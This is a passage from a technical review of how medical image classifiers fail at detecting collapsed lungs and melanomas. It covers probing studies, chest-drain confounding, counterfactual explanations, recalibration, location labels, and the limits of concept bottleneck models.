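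HuatuoGPT's results for other findings show that recall can be a poor measure of what the features encode. When asked for a one-word answer, the model found 79% of nodules and only 6% of collapsed lungs, yet the probe's AUC was lower for nodules (0.543) than for collapsed lungs (0.613). The one-word format increased false alarms for nodules by about as much as correct detections, so the model was answering "yes" more often without distinguishing nodules any better.

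### Was the finding suppressed at the output?

Kale and Bajwa conclude that collapsed lungs are "represented internally but suppressed at the output," but their results on NIH-CXR14 offer little support for this. The probes on the two failing models scored not far above chance, with a 95% interval of 0.507 to 0.583 for Qwen. If the output were discarding a usable signal, the probe should rank images better than the model's own answers do, but for both failing models it ranked them slightly worse. Each probe had only about 690 training images and may have missed some information, but the comparison gives no evidence that the output weights are at fault.

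The threshold was clearly wrong for these images, as Kale and Bajwa say of Qwen, but moving it would not have helped much. If the answer scores follow normal curves with equal spread, then with the best threshold Qwen would classify about 56% of a balanced set correctly and HuatuoGPT about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the shortfall on NIH-CXR14 therefore looks like a feature fault.

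The higher probe scores on SIIM-ACR are stronger evidence of an output fault, but the audit reports the AUC of the models' own answers only for NIH-CXR14. If Qwen's answers also had an AUC of about 0.72 on SIIM-ACR, the output fault would lie only in its threshold, whereas an AUC near 0.5 would place it in the output weights. Under the same assumption about normal curves, a well-placed threshold on the probes would classify only 66% to 68% of a balanced set correctly, while Lingshu's answers reached 81%, so the failing models' features were probably weaker as well.

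"Suppressed" also suggests that a later step blocks a signal that would otherwise have produced a "Yes." Kale and Bajwa acknowledge that their probes don't show what information the models use, and they did not change the activations to find out.

They also probed every layer. Collapsed lungs were easiest to detect in the late layers of Lingshu (around layer 27) and MedGemma (layers 19 to 24). In Qwen, the AUC was highest at layer 1, at 0.634, and fell toward the output. The loss may be very small, however, because when they chose the layer inside cross-validation, Qwen's AUC was only 0.578, which lies within the interval for the last layer.

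### Drains in both collections

The probes might also have detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Kale and Bajwa checked for this in three ways.

They first restricted the positive images from NIH-CXR14 to 92 that a model had labeled as drain-free. The AUC fell to 0.631 for MedGemma, 0.598 for Lingshu, 0.421 for Qwen and 0.411 for HuatuoGPT. A probe that relies on drains would score slightly below 0.5, as Qwen's and HuatuoGPT's did. The sample is small and its labels are uncertain, but it gives no evidence that the failing models represented untreated collapsed lungs.

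Next, they subtracted the direction of a drain probe from the activations. No AUC changed by more than 0.067, although the drain probes had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.98. But they don't report whether a new probe could still detect drains afterward.

They treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive check because a radiologist's outline shows that the lung is collapsed. This rules out images in which the drain has already re-expanded the lung. But a lung can be collapsed with a drain in place, so a probe can still use the drain to predict the outline.

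SIIM-ACR isn't an independent collection either. SIIM, the imaging informatics society that helped run the competition behind it, describes the images as public NIH chest X-rays with new annotations. *Weakly-Supervised Segmentation for Disease Localization in Chest X-Ray Images* (2020) calls them a relabeled subset of the NIH collection.

Drains are a strong confounder in SIIM-ACR. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (2022), Saab, Hooper and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset with yes-or-no labels for collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.909 on the whole test set. On images that broke the usual link between drains and collapsed lungs (collapsed lungs without a drain, and other lungs with one), its AUC was 0.455, which is worse than chance.

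Cleaner labels don't fully explain why the probes scored higher on SIIM-ACR. Removing random label errors should increase every probe's distance from 0.5 by the same factor. But the distance on SIIM-ACR was about 1.2 times that on NIH-CXR14 for Lingshu and MedGemma, 2.2 times for HuatuoGPT and 4.8 times for Qwen. Noisy training labels may have harmed the weaker probes more, and the mix of cases differed, but the probes may also have relied more on drains. Saab's team labeled drains in part of SIIM-ACR, so researchers could test this by scoring the probes on images without drains.

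### Tracing one error to a feature

AUCs describe a whole test set, so they can't explain why a classifier missed the disease in a particular patient. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents a method that looks for a small, realistic change in named features that would correct a single mistake.

They start by training a linear probe for each feature in a library, using the penultimate layer, and discard any probe with a validation accuracy below 70%. For a misclassified image with activations *z* and correct diagnosis *y*, they then choose one weight *w*ᵢ per feature to minimize

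L(*y*, *z* + Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) + α Σ|*w*ᵢ| + β‖*w*‖.

L is the log loss of the classifier's output layer on the altered activations. Each *c*ᵢ is a probe's direction, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds as much of the feature as the strongest example in the data has. The two penalties keep most of the weights close to zero, so the explanation involves only a few features.

The method also limits each weight so that the method can't add a feature that the probe already detects in the image, remove one that the probe doesn't detect, or push a feature beyond the strongest example. Without these limits, it might attribute a mistake on a photograph of a dog to a lack of water when the dog is standing in water.

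Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with planted weaknesses. In one network's training images, for example, dogs appeared only in snow, and the network misclassified dogs elsewhere. On average, the planted feature was among the top three explanations for 95% of the errors, compared with 2% for random choices and 4% for control networks with no planted weakness.

They also tried the method on two medical classifiers. One, a ResNet-18 for 114 skin conditions, was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, the method ranked dark skin among the three features whose removal would most help the correct diagnosis. The other classifier had learned to detect collapsed lungs only from frontal X-rays. For each of 150 misclassified X-rays taken from the side, the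 method's top explanation was the side view.

In both cases, the explanation matched a gap that the team could already see in the training data. The team did not test whether adding the missing images and retraining would have corrected the errors. Both explanations concern the kind of image or patient, not a clinical sign that the network failed to represent.

Developers could apply the method to clinical signs. Suppose a radiologist sees a pleural line in an X-ray that the classifier misdiagnosed. If the probe doesn't detect the line in that image, and adding the line's direction to the network's activations corrects the diagnosis, the network probably failed to represent this line. If the probe does detect it, the fault is more likely to be in the output weights, or in other features that lowered the score.

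However, the method can't attribute an error to a sign that the network never represents. The probe for that sign would fail the 70% cutoff and be left out of the library, so the method could only explain the error with the remaining features.

### Repairs to the output

Lowering the threshold requires no training, only labeled patients for choosing the new value. It detects more disease but also causes more false alarms, and it can't improve how the classifier ranks patients. A single threshold is also not enough if the classifier's scores are too high for one group of patients and too low for another, as happens when it relies on drains.

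Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested a repair for this case. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, selected so that 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and most of the others did not. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern and 0.226 on those that did not.

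They left the network alone and recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without a drain. The aim was to undo the effect of how common the disease had been in each group. If a fraction π of a group's images show the disease, a score *r* can be adjusted to a common rate of 50% by

new odds = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose π is 0.75 for images with a drain and 0.25 for images without one. The score for a collapsed lung without a drain rises from 0.40 to 0.67, while the score for a normal lung with a drain falls from 0.60 to 0.33, so the collapsed lung now correctly scores higher. The team applied the same principle but fitted a more flexible adjustment on validation images.

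After recalibration, the AUC was 0.73 both on images that followed the pattern and on images that broke it. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network still contained the features for recognizing collapsed lungs and that the output was the main problem. The result supports this conclusion, because the adjustment keeps the order of scores within each group and so could only have helped if those scores already reflected something besides drains.

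They also compared this with retraining only the last layer on a small set in which drains were balanced. They summarized the two AUCs with their harmonic mean, which is low if either AUC is low. The harmonic mean was 0.37 for the original network, 0.56 after retraining the last layer and 0.73 after recalibration.

These figures are imprecise. The test set had 100 images, so each AUC comes from about 50, and Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of roughly ±0.14 around 0.73. Recalibration also lowered the AUC on images that followed the pattern, from 0.995. In a hospital where most collapsed lungs already have drains, the recalibrated classifier could look worse overall while being much better for untreated patients.

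The software also needs information on whether each new patient has a drain. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Damgaard, Eriksen and colleagues (2023) showed that a detector trained without expert labels could supply this. Two of them, neither with medical training, labeled drains in 3,543 X-rays, and a network trained on these labels had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90 on two sets labeled by a radiologist.

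Labels for the disease itself are harder to get right. Damgaard and colleagues found at best moderate agreement between the report-based labels in NIH-CXR14 and three sets of labels from experts who looked at the images. Developers who refit an output layer to labels with the same errors as the original ones will reproduce the fault. This would probably happen with the bone X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, where many worn joints were labeled "normal."

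### Repairs to the features

If even a refitted output layer does poorly and the ceiling is high, the developers have to change the features. One way is to train the network on more informative labels. Saab and colleagues compared networks trained on yes-or-no labels with networks trained on boxes around the abnormality or on exact outlines, both for collapsed lungs and for melanomas. The confounders for melanomas included hair, rulers and ink marks.

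| Training labels | Collapsed lung, all images | Collapsed lung, drain pattern reversed | Melanoma, confounders reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

For collapsed lungs, the overall AUC hardly changed, but the AUC on images that broke the drain pattern rose from below chance to 0.820. Boxes did not help with melanoma. The team suspects this is because the boxes covered about 50% more of the image than the outlines did and so included more of the hair and markings.

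Location labels need not be very expensive. Saab and colleagues estimate that labeling 10,000 images with the disease would cost an extra $280 for boxes or $12,200 for outlines, assuming one second per click and a clinician paid $100 an hour. With only 600 training images, networks trained on boxes or outlines had AUCs of about 0.65 on the images that did not fit the drain pattern.

The labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the networks trained on boxes and outlines also had a different architecture from the yes-or-no network and trained on altered copies of the images as well. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* provides some independent evidence that detailed labels help. Its team collected 1,526 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 4,587 without, and marked the collapses in the images. According to a summary by the European Society of Radiology, training with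 these marks improved detection and reduced the influence of drains.

It is also unclear whether location labels fixed the features. Training on them changes the whole network, including its output, and Saab's team did not probe the chest X-ray networks before and after. Kina and Petersen recalibrated a DenseNet with a similar failure and corrected much of it without changing the features. They report that recalibration did better than Saab's method on SIIM-ACR. Fixing a failure by changing the whole network therefore doesn't show that the features were at fault, which is a good reason to try correcting the output first.

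Developers can also add labels for the signs and for the confounders. Saab and colleagues describe a chest X-ray network that another team trained on 127 labels, five of them for chest tubes. Its performance did not drop on images without tubes. This result is encouraging for sign labels, but it doesn't show which of the 127 labels mattered.

If the network has seen too few cases of a certain kind, developers can collect more. The dolphin experiment, in which accuracy on dolphins fell after researchers removed most of them from the training data, suggests that this should work. Developers can also give more weight to the difficult images already in the training set, which requires no new images. Saab and colleagues tried two methods that find such images without drain labels. One emphasizes images that a first network got wrong, and the other groups images by their activations and emphasizes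 the groups with the worst results. The methods raised the AUC on images that broke the drain pattern from 0.455 to 0.559 and 0.634, well below what boxes achieved. *Automated Identification of Challenging Samples* (2024) tracks a network's errors during training for a similar purpose, and developers could use its output to decide what kind of patient to look for.

Sharper images are worth the cost of retraining only if the ceiling networks have shown that shrinking the images removed the sign.

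### When the named signs are not enough

Some networks are designed to make faults easier to locate. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named signs and then makes the diagnosis from that list alone. If it misses a melanoma, a dermatologist can check whether it predicted a sign incorrectly or made the wrong diagnosis from correct signs. But if the listed signs aren't enough to determine the diagnosis, neither better features nor better output weights will help.

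*Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) measured this limit on derm7pt, the larger of the skin collections that Lucieri and colleagues probed. Experts had labeled its 1,011 images for the seven signs on a melanoma checklist. The images show 305 combinations of these signs, 50 of which occur both in melanomas and in other lesions. For example, four images have irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil, but no other signs of note. Two are melanomas and two are not, so any rule based only on the checklist must get two wrong.

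The best possible rule gives each combination its most common diagnosis. It is right for all 705 images with an unambiguous combination and for 226 of the other 306, so its accuracy is

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%.

No model that makes a yes-or-no diagnosis of melanoma from these expert labels alone can do better on this collection. The checklist is least decisive for melanoma, the disease it is meant to detect, because the ambiguous combinations include 136 of the 252 melanomas (54%).

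The true limit for new patients may be lower. A combination that occurs in only one image counts as unambiguous, and with 305 combinations among 1,011 images, some probably look unambiguous only because few patients had them. The limit is also calculated for a model that identifies every sign exactly as the experts did. In the team's tests, on a version of the collection without the ambiguous images, the best model identified the signs with an accuracy of only 0.70.

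This limit doesn't apply to an ordinary convolutional classifier, which can use anything in the image. It also doesn't apply to a concept bottleneck model that passes on a probability for each sign instead of a definite label, since the probabilities can carry extra information about the lesion. Developers would need to add signs to the list or grade the existing ones more finely to raise the limit for models that use definite labels. Nápoles and colleagues instead propose removing the ambiguous images from the collection. This makes the benchmark consistent, but it excludes more than half of the melanomas, so a good score doesn't show how well a model classifies those.
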